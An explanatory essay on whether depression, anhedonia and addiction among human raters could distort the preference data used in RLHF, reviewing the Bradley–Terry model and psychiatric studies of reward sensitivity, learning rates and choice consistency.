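# Whose feedback counts when raters differ in reward sensitivity: depression, anhedonia and addiction in AI preference data

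## How people's ratings train AI models, and why raters' mental health might matter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI models on people's judgements of which answers are better. Developers apply it mostly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, after the models have learned to predict text. The people who make these judgements are called raters, whether or not a company pays them. Developers usually pool the judgements as if every rater made them in the same way.

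Psychiatrists and neuroscientists have long studied how depression, anhedonia (a loss of interest or pleasure) and addiction affect the way people learn from rewards, want them and enjoy them. Raters report which of two responses they find better, so a condition that changes how much better one thing feels than another might also change their ratings, and through them a model that many other people use. Answering whether this happens, and whether it would be a problem, requires psychology, statistics and ethics.

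### From a choice between two answers to a trained model

A model that only predicts text makes a poor assistant, so developers usually begin by having people write good answers and training the model to imitate those answers. But written answers are expensive, and qualities like tone or politeness have no single correct version to copy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the field for statisticians, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In the next stage, raters therefore compare answers instead of writing them.

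One of the survey's examples comes from PRISM, a public dataset with feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. A participant asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and suggested checking a current source. The participant preferred the second answer. The question, the two answers and the participant's preference make up one data point.

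Developers use many such data points to build a reward model, a second AI model that takes a question and an answer and scores the answer with a single number. Typically they take a language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a score. Then they adjust the whole model until the answers raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.

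Raters play no part in the last stage. The language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty if the language model changes too much from its starting point. The penalty is needed because the scores only approximate what people want, and heavy training on them can produce answers that score well but read badly, such as repetitive or padded ones. In this standard version, raters' comparisons reach the finished model only through the scores, so a preference that barely affects the scores is unlikely to affect the model.

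To fit the scores, developers need an assumption about how a preference turns into a choice. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B:

P(A over B) = σ(u(A) − u(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here u(A) is the utility of answer A, meaning how good it is for the rater, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The difference u(A) − u(B) is the utility gap. A rater with a gap of zero picks A half the time, one with a gap of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time, and one with a gap of 2 picks it 88% of the time. The last two raters both prefer A, but the one with the smaller gap picks it less often.

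The formula depends only on the gap between the two answers' utilities. Adding ten points to both leaves the choice rate unchanged, which is why Liu and colleagues stress that comparisons can reveal only differences. A person who came to enjoy every answer less by the same amount would therefore choose exactly as before. If their reduced enjoyment instead shrank the gap from 2 to 0.5, they would pick their preferred answer 62% of the time rather than 88%.

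Developers fit the reward model by looking for the scores r that make the observed choices most probable. To do this, they maximise the average of log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the whole dataset. That expression has a single r and no term for the rater, so it assumes that all raters share one preference mechanism. Liu and colleagues say that real raters differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and that ignoring these differences can bias the scores. Some researchers therefore add a number for each rater's consistency.

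Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons, still makes the same assumption because its derivation relies on the Bradley–Terry formula. In October 2026, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* still described Bradley–Terry comparisons as the common way to model preference data.

The formula relies on older assumptions about people. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lists three: each person has a preference about the answers, the rating task captures it, and combining the ratings recovers the truth when people disagree. Work on pluralistic alignment, which tries to train AI on differing values instead of a single average, has mostly challenged the third. Ghafouri and colleagues challenge the first two, arguing that people routinely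 answer questions on which they have no opinion. A rater with a dulled response to reward might fit neither criticism, because their preference could be real and accurately recorded but weak.

### Where human ratings still enter

This matters today because developers still use human ratings, although two substitutes have replaced some of them.

The first is AI feedback. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of written principles, and an AI evaluator then picks the better of two answers in place of a human rater. This costs far less than human rating, and Liu and colleagues report that it can match human feedback on tasks such as summarisation and dialogue. They add that many systems keep some human supervision to maintain quality. An AI evaluator's preferences may also partly reflect human ratings used in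 its own training, in which case replacing the raters would not entirely remove their influence.

Automatically checkable rewards are the other substitute. A program can test a piece of code or the answer to a mathematics problem and return 1 or 0, without needing anyone's preference. But a program cannot check whether a letter of condolence has the right tone. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) observe that many realistic language tasks are hard to check reliably with an automatic method, and they see reliance on human feedback growing for that reason. Liu and colleagues also treat checkable rewards as a complement to human feedback, which they consider necessary for subjective tasks.

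It is harder to find out how much human rating goes into any particular commercial model. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), most providers depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about the process. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a safety and capability document published with the model, Anthropic writes that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks, but the passage on these workers gives no numbers. Anthropic also writes that it aimed the later stages of training at the values in a written constitution. Human choices are therefore still part of training, though outsiders cannot tell how large a part. Any distortion in those choices would matter most for open-ended, personal conversations, which no program can score.

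### Depression, anhedonia and addiction

The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), a US government agency, runs a yearly national survey, which more than 60,000 people answered in 2025. It defines a major depressive episode as at least two weeks in which a person felt depressed or lost interest or pleasure in daily activities for most of the day, nearly every day, and also had trouble with such things as sleep, appetite, energy, concentration or self-worth. *Release of the 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health* (SAMHSA, 2026) reports that 7.4% of US adults, or 19.7 million people, had an episode in the past year. The rate was 14.2% among adults aged 18 to 25 and 4.0% among those aged 50 or older.

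The figure depends a good deal on the measure. *Depression Prevalence in Adolescents and Adults* (Brody and Hughes, 2025), a data brief from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), used a different survey that covered only the past two weeks and found depression in 13.1% of people aged 12 and over. Worldwide, the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that 280 million people had depression in 2019, including 5% of all adults. Depressive and anxiety disorders are the most common mental disorders in both sexes, according to WHO's *World mental health today* (2025).

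Anhedonia is reduced interest in, or pleasure from, things a person would usually find rewarding. A standard screening question, in CDC's *Anxiety and Depression*, asks how often people have been bothered by "having little interest or pleasure in doing things". Anhedonia is a core symptom of depression, but a person can have depression without it, because SAMHSA's definition accepts either low mood or lost interest. *Association between anhedonia severity and clinical, humanistic, and economic outcomes*, a 2025 study of US adults, gives its prevalence among patients with major depression as 37% to 70%. *Understanding anhedonia in major depressive disorder in Japan* (2025) reports 66.9%, based on a questionnaire about everyday pleasures.

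These figures come from clinical studies. The official surveys above count people with depression, not people with anhedonia, and the Japanese researchers gave their pleasure questionnaire only to respondents with depression, so it yields no rate for the general public. Applying the 37–70% range to the 7.4% of US adults with a recent episode suggests, as a rough guess, that 3 to 5 in 100 adults had both depression and anhedonia within a year. That estimate excludes anhedonia in other illnesses. A 2026 review, *Link Between Anhedonia, Reward Dysfunction, and Eating Behavior*, reports it in about 40–60% of patients with schizophrenia and in widely varying shares of people with Parkinson's disease.

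In everyday speech, addiction means being unable to stop something despite the harm it does. SAMHSA measures substance use disorder, which it describes as impairment from the repeated use of alcohol or other drugs, such as health problems or failure to meet responsibilities at work, school or home. It reports that 15.3% of people aged 12 or older, or 44.6 million, had a substance use disorder in 2025. Alcohol use disorder affected 25.7 million people and drug use disorders affected 26.0 million, including 7.1 million who had both. The most common drug use disorder involved marijuana (19.3 million people); opioid use disorder affected 4.0 million. The category is broader than most people's picture of addiction because it includes mild cases, but narrower because it leaves out gambling.

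The conditions also overlap. SAMHSA's *2025 Companion Infographic Report* (2026) estimates that 2.8% of adults, or 7.3 million people, had both a major depressive episode and a substance use disorder in the past year. The survey excludes people in jails and mental hospitals and homeless people outside shelters, so it probably misses some of the most severe cases.

None of these figures was measured in raters. If a pool of 1,000 raters resembled the US adult population, about 74 would have had a depressive episode in the past year, but companies do not choose raters at random. Even so, given these figures, a large pool probably includes some people with these conditions.

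### The argument in five premises

The case for concern runs like this:

1. Depression, anhedonia and addiction change how people process reward.
2. The change carries over to the ratings that people with these conditions give to AI outputs.
3. Pooling then gives those ratings less weight.
4. The lesser weight is wrong.
5. Some training method or recruitment policy does better.

The conclusion that developers should change what they do depends on all five premises, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about one in three. The argument also has to be made separately for each condition, since a finding about anhedonia may not hold for alcohol use disorder.

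The claim about reward processing has to be tested in clinical and laboratory studies. It could fail if the differences between patients and other people turned out to be small or inconsistent, or if something else, such as tiredness or medication, caused them.

Even if the differences are real, they might not affect ratings. A person who takes little pleasure in anything can still see that Cyril Ramaphosa is a better answer than Jacob Zuma, because that comparison depends on knowledge. An effect seems more plausible when two answers are equally accurate and one is warmer or funnier. It would also be more plausible if Kim and colleagues are right that people's preferences often reflect the outcomes they anticipate and the alternatives they imagine, since depression might dampen anticipation. Their evidence is that a training method built on this idea performs better on mathematics benchmarks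 and preference datasets, which doesn't directly show how raters think.

Whether pooling then gives the ratings less weight is a statistical question. In the Bradley–Terry model, a rater with a gap of 2 between two answers' scores chooses the preferred answer, on average, 76 more times than the other in every hundred comparisons. For a rater with a gap of 0.5, the difference is 24. That is the intuition behind the premise. But a condition could change what people prefer without changing how strongly they prefer it. Raters with depression might, for example, favour plainer answers just as strongly as others favour cheerful ones, and they would then have the same weight as any other minority.

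No experiment can establish that giving some raters less weight is wrong. Under the summed-utility standard, the right choice for a group maximises the total of everyone's utilities, so someone with less at stake should have less influence, and the pooled model may be weighting raters correctly. The lesser weight is a defect under the equal-say standard, where each person's preferences count the same however strongly they are felt. Separately, an illness might distort a person's judgement, which could justify giving their ratings less weight under either standard.

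Even if the complaint is sound, the remedy could fail. A method that gives weak preferences more weight might also give more weight to careless clicks, and a company that deliberately recruited raters with depression would have to ask applicants about their health.

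## Reward sensitivity, learning rate and choice consistency in depression and anhedonia

Laboratory studies of reward usually have people play a simple game for small payments. A participant might choose between two pictures a hundred times, with one picture paying out more often than the other. On average, people with depression pick the better picture slightly less often than people without depression. This might be because each payment means less to them, because they take longer to learn which picture is better, or because they know which is better and still pick the other fairly often.

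These explanations have different consequences for AI training. A rater comparing two answers does not need to learn from a series of payments, so slow learning might not affect their ratings. A weaker response to reward is more worrying because it could shrink the difference the rater perceives between a good answer and a better one.

### A model of learning from reward

Much of the research relies on a model in which people hold an expectation of what each option will bring and correct it after every outcome. Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013), in *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning*, write the correction in two steps:

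δ = ρr − Q

new Q = Q + εδ

Q is the person's current expectation for the option they chose. The reward r is 1 if they received a payment and 0 if they did not. Reward sensitivity, ρ, is how much the payment is worth to them, so ρr is the value they got from that choice. The prediction error, δ, is ρr minus Q. The learning rate, ε, is the fraction of the prediction error, between 0 and 1, that is added to Q to form the new expectation.

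Suppose someone with ρ = 4 and ε = 0.2 starts out expecting nothing. If their first choice pays, the prediction error is 4 and their expectation rises to 0.8. If the same option then pays nothing, the error is −0.8 and the expectation falls to 0.64. Over many tries, the expectation settles around ρ times the chance of a payment, because at that level the errors cancel out on average. This is about 3.0 for an option that pays 75% of the time and 1.2 for one that pays 30% of the time.

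Choice consistency, β, governs how people turn these expectations into choices:

P(better option) = σ(β(Q of better option − Q of worse option))

Here σ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry model, and psychologists call β the inverse temperature. With a large β, a person almost always picks the option they expect more from, and with β = 0 they pick at random. The person in the example has a gap of 1.8 between the two options, so with β = 1 they pick the better one 86% of the time.

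The table shows the effect of lowering one quantity at a time. The percentages are for someone whose expectations are at their average level after 10 or 100 tries of each option.

| Person | ρ | β | ε | Picks better option after 10 tries of each | After 100 tries of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 83% | 86% |
| Half the reward sensitivity | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 69% | 71% |
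| Half the choice consistency | 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 69% | 71% |
| A quarter of the learning rate | 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 67% | 86% |

The slow learner does badly at first but ends up choosing as well as the person in the starting example. Slow learning could easily look like low sensitivity in an experiment that stopped after ten tries, but a longer experiment could distinguish the two.

A longer experiment would not separate reward sensitivity (ρ) from choice consistency (β), because halving either one has the same effect on choices throughout. Halving ρ halves every expectation, and therefore the gap between the options, while halving β halves the effect of that gap on choice. In this model, β and ρ affect choices only through their product, so nobody can tell from the choices alone whether a person cares less about the payment or follows their own preferences less consistently.

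### Caring less or choosing less consistently

Researchers usually deal with this problem by omitting one of the two quantities. The model used by Huys and colleagues has no β, so its estimate of ρ also reflects inconsistency in how people use what they have learned. Other models have β but no ρ, so differences in reward sensitivity affect their estimates of β. Pike and Robinson (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals*, warn that inverse temperature combines random noise, sensitivity to outcomes and exploration, which is the willingness to try other options to learn what rewards they give.

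Huys and colleagues reported that depression lowers reward sensitivity. *Challenging the negative learning bias hypothesis of depression* (Brolsma, Vrijsen and colleagues, 2022) cites the same finding as evidence that people with depression make more variable decisions. Both descriptions fit participants' choices equally well.

Ratings have the same problem. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only how often a rater picks each answer, and a rater who picks their preferred answer 71% of the time instead of 86% could have a weaker preference or choose more randomly. Collecting more comparisons from that rater would measure the 71% more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

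Separating the two takes other evidence, such as people's ratings of how much they enjoy a reward, or their response times. Drift diffusion models, for example, use both what a person chose and how quickly, treating a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence that ends at a threshold. Dillon, Belleau and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to unmedicated adults with depression in *Using Drift Diffusion and RL Models to Disentangle Effects of Depression*.

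### Evidence that anhedonia lowers reward sensitivity

Huys and colleagues combined six experiments that used the same task to test whether anhedonia goes with lower reward sensitivity or with slower learning. On each trial, a cartoon face appears without a mouth. A mouth, usually 13 or 11.5 millimetres long, then flashes for a tenth of a second, and the participant presses a key to say whether it was long or short. Correct answers earn a payment 75% of the time for one mouth and 30% of the time for the other, but nobody tells the participants this. The mouths are hard to tell apart, so people often have to guess, and they earn more if they guess the better-paid mouth.

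The data covered 392 sessions with 313 people. Participants included 23 people in a depressive episode and 25 matched controls, as well as healthy volunteers with high or low depression scores and people who had recovered from depression. The remaining experiments involved bipolar disorder, stress, and pramipexole, a drug that acts on the brain's dopamine system.

Participants who reported more symptoms of anhedonia had lower reward sensitivity (p = 0.005 after a correction for eight comparisons), but their learning rates showed no such relationship. When the researchers compared people in a depressive episode with controls, they found strong evidence that a difference in reward sensitivity explained the data better than a difference in learning rate. Pramipexole, by contrast, mainly reduced the learning rate, which is some evidence that the task can distinguish the two. People who had recovered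 from depression did not differ significantly from those who had never had it, so the change may last only as long as the illness.

The group comparison, however, is weak evidence that patients and controls differ. It only shows which of two possible differences explains the data better, and one can be much better than the other without being much better than no difference at all. When Huys and colleagues compared each explanation with a model in which patients and controls were alike, no Bayes factor (a ratio of how well two models explain the data) was above 3, and they count even ratios of 3 to 10 as weak evidence. The link between ρ and anhedonia scores across all participants is therefore the stronger result.

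That link could still be partly an artefact, because a change in ρ can have much the same effect as a change in ε when a model is fitted to real choices. Their estimates were correlated at −0.41. To check, the researchers used the model to generate 70 artificial datasets and repeated the analysis on each. The link between anhedonia and ρ usually reappeared (median p = 0.04), and no link with ε emerged (median p = 0.71).

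The missing β is harder to deal with. The model has a separate parameter for how well participants followed the instruction to report the mouth they saw. General carelessness should lower that parameter too, so a distracted participant is somewhat less likely to be mistaken for one who is insensitive to reward. But people with anhedonia might still have valued the payments normally and let that value guide fewer of their guesses.

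### How large the differences are

A single task cannot show how much reward processing differs in general between people with depression and healthy people. Halahakoon, Kieslich and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Processing Behavior in Depressed Participants Relative to Healthy Volunteers*, combined 48 studies, with 3,154 participants in all, that compared people diagnosed with major depression to healthy controls. They expressed each result as a standardised mean difference, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The difference across all tasks was 0.345, but it depended on what the task measured.

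| Component | What people do | Studies | People | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward bias | Lean towards the better-paid answer when unsure | 6 | 677 | 0.644 (0.270 to 1.017) |
| Reinforcement learning | Use feedback to find the option that pays more | 20 | 1,291 | 0.352 (0.115 to 0.588) |
| Option valuation | Choose between options with stated rewards, costs or odds | 9 | 639 | 0.309 (0.147 to 0.471) |
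| Response vigour | Respond faster when a reward is available | 12 | 499 | 0.083 (−0.144 to 0.309) |

The largest difference comes from the kind of task that Huys and colleagues analysed, so the two findings may be based partly on the same experiments. Poor eyesight or concentration probably does not explain the difference, since in most of these studies people with depression could tell the images apart about as well as controls.

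Option valuation is the closest match to what raters do, because participants see what each option offers and pick one, with nothing to learn from earlier rounds. In one such task, people with depression were less willing to bet heavily when the odds were good. Results were unusually consistent across the nine studies, with no detectable variation beyond chance. But the rewards were things like money and points, and someone who avoids a large bet may be cautious about losing without caring any less about winning.

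A difference of 0.345 leaves the two groups largely overlapping. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen healthy person would respond more strongly to reward than a randomly chosen person with depression about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Great Expectations* (Nielson, Keren and colleagues, 2020) made the same kind of conversion for studies of the brain's electrical response to reward, where the average difference was 0.38, and got 61%. For a two-question depression questionnaire, the figure is about 90%. A developer therefore could not use reward tasks to identify raters with depression, or assume that a rater with depression has low reward sensitivity.

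The true difference may be smaller than 0.345. Halahakoon and colleagues found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. The studies also averaged only 33 people per group, while reliably detecting a difference of this size takes 133. The typical study had a 22% chance of detecting a real effect, and small studies that do find one tend to exaggerate it.

Income could push the estimate the other way. None of the 48 studies accounted for it, although people with depression have lower household incomes on average. A few dollars mean more to someone with less money, so people with depression would respond more strongly to payments, which could hide some of the loss of sensitivity.

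Among the 18 studies that reported anhedonia scores, the analysis did not find larger differences in those whose patients had more severe anhedonia. This gives little support to the idea that anhedonia in particular is responsible, but the test is weak because it compares whole studies instead of individuals. Medication had no detectable effect on the size of the differences either.

All of these studies compared people at one point in time, so they can't show whether depression changes reward processing or the reverse. Nielson and colleagues combined studies that followed people over time and found that those with weaker brain responses to reward later developed slightly worse symptoms, with correlations of −0.10 for brain scans and −0.18 for electrical recordings. A weak response to reward might therefore come first, or a third factor might cause both. Either way, a rater with depression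 might have smaller utility gaps. The direction of causation matters more for the claim that an illness has distorted someone's judgement, because that claim is true only if the person would have responded differently without the illness.

### Why two analyses of the same studies disagree

The studies that Halahakoon and colleagues combined mostly measured how well people did, which doesn't show whether ρ, β or ε was responsible. To examine these quantities directly, Pike and Robinson collected 27 studies that had fitted learning models to the choices of 3,085 participants (1,242 with a mood or anxiety disorder), and analysed them in two ways.

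In the conventional analysis, which averaged the published estimates, patients had lower choice consistency than controls (standardised difference −0.215, 95% interval −0.354 to −0.077). Their learning rates did not differ significantly for either rewards or punishments such as losing money.

For the other analysis, the researchers used each participant's estimates to simulate their choices in five standard tasks. They then fitted one common set of models to all the simulated choices and compared patients with controls again. The difference in consistency almost disappeared (0.003). Patients now had a higher learning rate for punishments (0.107) and a very slightly lower one for rewards (−0.021). Pike and Robinson tentatively concluded that how people learn from outcomes may matter more than how much they like or dislike them, which is nearly the opposite of what Huys and colleagues had concluded.

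The two analyses disagree partly because they used different sets of studies. The simulation included all 27 studies, but no quantity was reported in all of them, so the conventional analysis of each quantity had to drop the studies that lacked it. Only 19 studies reported choice consistency, and only 14 had separate learning rates for reward and punishment.

The original studies also used different tasks and models, so a quantity with the same name may not mean the same thing in each. The simulation was designed to remove these differences. But when researchers fit new models to a set of choices, they can attribute a difference between people to a different quantity than the original study did, just as slow learning and low consistency look alike in the first ten tries of the worked example.

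More seriously, when Pike and Robinson tested the simulation, it recovered differences in sensitivity less well than other differences and generally underestimated effects. They also found a larger difference in consistency when they accounted for study quality. The figure of 0.003 is therefore weak evidence that patients and controls are equally sensitive or consistent.

The simulation also assumes that a person's ρ, β and ε carry over from one task to another, which they do only imperfectly. The published interval for learning from punishment, 0.107 to 0.108, makes the result look far more certain than it is. The interval is narrow because the researchers could simulate millions of data points, but these were all based on data from 1,242 patients.

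The conventional result has the advantage of using estimates from choices people actually made, and it fits the small deficits in the larger set of 48 studies. It seems reasonable to accept that patients choose somewhat less consistently or care somewhat less about the outcome, though neither analysis can distinguish between the two. If the simulation is right and the main difference is in learning, there is less reason to worry about ratings, because comparing two answers involves little learning of this kind.

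### Studies that found no difference, or the opposite one

Some individual studies are hard to reconcile with lower reward sensitivity. In *Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression and Sensitivity to Symptom Change*, Brown, Zhu and colleagues (2021) had 69 people with depression and 32 without choose between pairs of abstract images. In each pair, one image had a 75% chance of giving the better outcome. Among the participants with depression, those with more anhedonia learned more slowly from rewards but were more sensitive to their size.

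When fitting a model, slower learning with higher sensitivity can be hard to distinguish from faster learning with lower sensitivity, although Brown and colleagues checked that their model could estimate learning rate and sensitivity separately. The pattern also disappeared when they included participants without depression, and a diagnosis of depression was not linked to either quantity. After 12 weeks of cognitive behavioural therapy, the 28 patients they retested tended to learn faster from rewards if their symptoms had improved. The evidence for this was weak, since the 90% interval for the relationship (0.001 to 0.41) only just excluded zero.

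Brolsma and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had chosen unusually simple cases, because many excluded patients with a second disorder. They tested 217 patients at a Dutch hospital, most of whom had several diagnoses, and 81 healthy controls. Participants chose between two coloured squares, one of which gave good feedback 80% of the time, and after 40 trials the squares swapped roles without warning. The 101 patients with current depression did not differ from the other groups in learning rate or consistency. The data were about 17 times more likely if there was no difference in learning rate than if there was one, and about 4.5 times more likely for consistency.

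This is good evidence against a general learning problem in ordinary psychiatric patients, but weaker evidence about reward sensitivity, because the "reward" was a green smiley face with a high-pitched sound. Halahakoon and colleagues had excluded studies with that kind of feedback because it may only inform people that they were right, and a person can use that information without enjoying it. Brolsma and colleagues also had no dedicated questionnaire for anhedonia.

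In the most direct test of anhedonia, *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task*, Ramaswamy, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) screened 1,000 people through Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, and selected 111 with high anhedonia and 95 with very low anhedonia. Each participant made 200 choices among three options whose chances of winning and losing tokens kept changing. The researchers expected the anhedonic group to have lower reward sensitivity, but its average was slightly higher, at 5.89 against 5.53, with a spread of more than 3 in both groups. Learning rates were also similar, and for each of the four quantities in the model, the data favoured no difference between the groups by a factor of 3 to 6.

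The result is important here because an online sample like this probably resembles a pool of raters more closely than hospital patients do. But the study could reliably detect only differences of 0.39 or more, so it could have missed one of 0.345. Ramaswamy and colleagues also did not ask about diagnoses or medication, and people who sign up for online studies may have milder anhedonia than people who seek treatment.

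Smaller results from 2025 are mixed. *Metabolism and the Mind*, a study of blood sugar and learning, found in an exploratory analysis that people with more symptoms of depression or anhedonia learned slightly faster from rewards (correlations of 0.18 and 0.19). In *Reward‐specific learning parameters change across normative adolescent development*, adolescents at high risk of depression learned more slowly from rewards, but only in early adolescence. *Anhedonia is associated with computational impairments in reward and effort learning* found no relationship between learning rates and either depression or anhedonia in young people, and its weak links with choice consistency were not significant after correction for the number of tests. The clearest support for lower reward sensitivity comes from the pilot stage of *A computational approach to understanding effort-based decision-making in depression*,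 in which people with lower mood placed less value on increasing rewards (a correlation of −0.344).

Studies have thus found higher, lower and unchanged learning rates in depression or anhedonia, and the same three results for reward sensitivity. Some of this variation would be expected from small studies of a small effect, and also if the tasks measured these quantities badly.

### Unreliable tasks and inattentive participants

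A good measure of reward sensitivity should give a similar result when the same person is tested again a week later. Researchers score this reliability from 0, where differences between people are all noise, to 1, where those differences stay the same from one session to the next. For a task with four options, *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters* reports 0.60 for learning from rewards and 0.52 for reward sensitivity. *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments*, which tested people many times with a game, found only 0.23 and 0.34.

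Practice also changes the scores. In *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, the average estimate of reward sensitivity almost tripled between the first session and one three days later. Participants had become better at the task, and this improvement raised the model's estimate of their sensitivity, although they presumably did not value the rewards three times as much as before.

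Random error of this kind makes real differences between groups look smaller. If the tasks behind the overall figure of 0.345 had a reliability of 0.52, the true difference would be about 0.48. Low reliability also makes a single session a poor measure of an individual, so a company could not use a short game to measure each rater's reward sensitivity.

Inattentive participants can create the opposite problem, an apparent difference where none exists, as Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures*. Most people in the general population score low on questionnaires about psychiatric symptoms. Someone who clicks at random lands near the middle of the scale and so appears to have many symptoms. On a questionnaire with nine items scored from 0 to 3, for example, a random clicker would average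 13.5 out of 27. The same person will probably click carelessly in the reward task, and people with more symptoms will then seem to respond less to reward.

Zorowitz and colleagues showed this with 779 people recruited online. The false correlations disappeared when they excluded participants who had answered the questionnaires carelessly. Excluding people who did badly on the task worked less well. Larger samples made the problem worse, because false correlations are more likely to reach statistical significance in them.

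The problem probably affects the 48 studies of diagnosed patients less than online studies that rely on questionnaires, because the patients had to meet formal diagnostic criteria. Ramaswamy and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check and found no effect of anhedonia. We would expect this result if carelessness had produced some of the earlier online findings, but one study cannot show that it did.

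The way people answer questionnaires can also distort other kinds of rating. Sarna, Dar and Mazor (2026) argue in *Biased and inattentive responding contribute to apparent metacognitive biases in mental health* that much of the reported link between psychiatric symptoms and people's confidence in their own decisions may come from inattention and a tendency to favour one end of a scale. Gillan, Fleming and colleagues (2026) accept in a published reply, *Disentangling biases in responding from substantive effects in computational psychiatry*, that such habits can inflate these links.

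Careless responding would cause the same problem for anyone looking for the effects of depression in AI preference data. If a company gave its raters a depression questionnaire and compared the scores with their ratings, careless raters would tend to have both high scores and inconsistent ratings. The company might conclude that depression weakens people's preferences, when the pattern came from raters who weren't reading the questions.

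### What a difference of this size would do to choices

The first premise of the argument, that these conditions change how people process reward, holds for depression in a weak form. On average, people with depression respond somewhat less to reward in laboratory tasks, and this finding is too common in studies of diagnosed patients to dismiss as careless responding by participants. The evidence on anhedonia alone is mixed. Researchers still disagree about whether the weaker response comes from lower sensitivity to reward, less consistent choices or a difference in learning.

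In the worked example, halving ρ reduced the better option's share of choices from 86% to 71%. The healthy comparison group in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues had a mean reward sensitivity of 5.53 (standard deviation 3.45). On those figures, halving sensitivity would take a standardised difference of 0.80, more than twice the average of 0.345 that Halahakoon and colleagues found. That average difference would lower sensitivity by about a fifth and the better option's share from 86% to 80%.

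This is a rough guess, because it applies an average from many kinds of task to a single quantity in one model. Some people with severe anhedonia may be much further from the average. But even if the whole laboratory difference carried over to ratings, how often a typical rater with depression picked the answer they preferred would change by a few percentage points.

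## What addiction changes in learning and wanting

The evidence on depression suggests, if anything, a slightly weaker response to rewards in general. The effects of addiction seem less uniform. Someone with an addiction may respond very strongly to the drug and anything that reminds them of it, but respond to money about as much as anyone else does. In some experiments, people with addictions are slow to learn from bad outcomes, and in others they react to them too quickly. A rater's addiction might therefore strengthen a few preferences and barely affect the rest.

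### Wanting a drug more without liking it more

People mostly want the things they enjoy, but in 1993 Robinson and Berridge proposed that addiction separates wanting from liking. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), they argue that repeated bouts of drug use make the brain's dopamine system more reactive in some people, especially when they come across something they associate with the drug. They also argue that this change can last for months or years after people stop using the drug, and that dopamine drives wanting but not pleasure. If all three claims are true, the urge to take a drug can grow while the enjoyment stays the same or declines.

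The claim about dopamine was the surprising one, because most researchers in the 1980s thought dopamine produced pleasure. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. When researchers destroyed almost all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains, the animals stopped eating and drinking voluntarily but still licked their lips when sugar solution entered their mouths. People with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, also give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes, even when they have little motivation to seek them out.

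In one experiment, cocaine users could press either of two buttons. One delivered salt water and the other a dose of cocaine too small to feel. The users said both buttons were worthless, and often insisted that they had tried them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. This is a problem for any method that infers preferences from choices, because a reward model trained on those presses would score cocaine above salt water even though the users saw no difference.

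Not everyone with a diagnosis has this sensitised wanting. Robinson and Berridge suspect that many people who misuse drugs in their twenties and later stop on their own never developed it. Other researchers argue that people with addictions mainly take drugs to escape withdrawal and distress. Robinson and Berridge accept that many do, but point out that people also relapse long after withdrawal has ended. Opioids are a harder case for their theory because withdrawal is severe. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (2026) examines this case.

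### Whether other rewards lose their appeal

Most of what raters compare has nothing to do with drugs, so their sensitivity to other rewards matters more. Some neuroscientists think addiction reduces this sensitivity. Robinson and Berridge quote a 2016 article in which Volkow and colleagues argued that reduced dopamine release makes the brain less sensitive to both drugs and other rewards. Robinson and Berridge reply that some studies find no such reduction in dopamine release, and that where it exists, heavy drug use may have caused it. Whether drug use caused the reduction matters for explaining how addiction starts, but reduced sensitivity could affect ratings either way.

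Lim, Cardinal and colleagues (2021) tested the idea more directly in a behavioural experiment, *Impaired Learning From Negative Feedback in Stimulant Use Disorder*, which compared 44 men dependent on cocaine with 41 men who were not. Participants chose between coloured circles, trying to win 50 pence in some rounds and to avoid losing 50 pence in others. The better circle gave the better result 70% of the time. "Reinforcement sensitivity", which is how strongly learned values drive people's choices, was lower in the cocaine group by 1.93 (95% interval 0.035 to 3.85).

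That quantity combines ρ and β, so the men might have cared less about the money or followed their own valuations less consistently. Participants also rated how willing they would be to pick up a 50 pence coin from the floor. The cocaine group averaged 87 out of 100 and the controls 82, and the lack of a significant difference favours inconsistency. But the cocaine group had about 40% less disposable income, which could make a coin matter more to them and hide some loss of interest.

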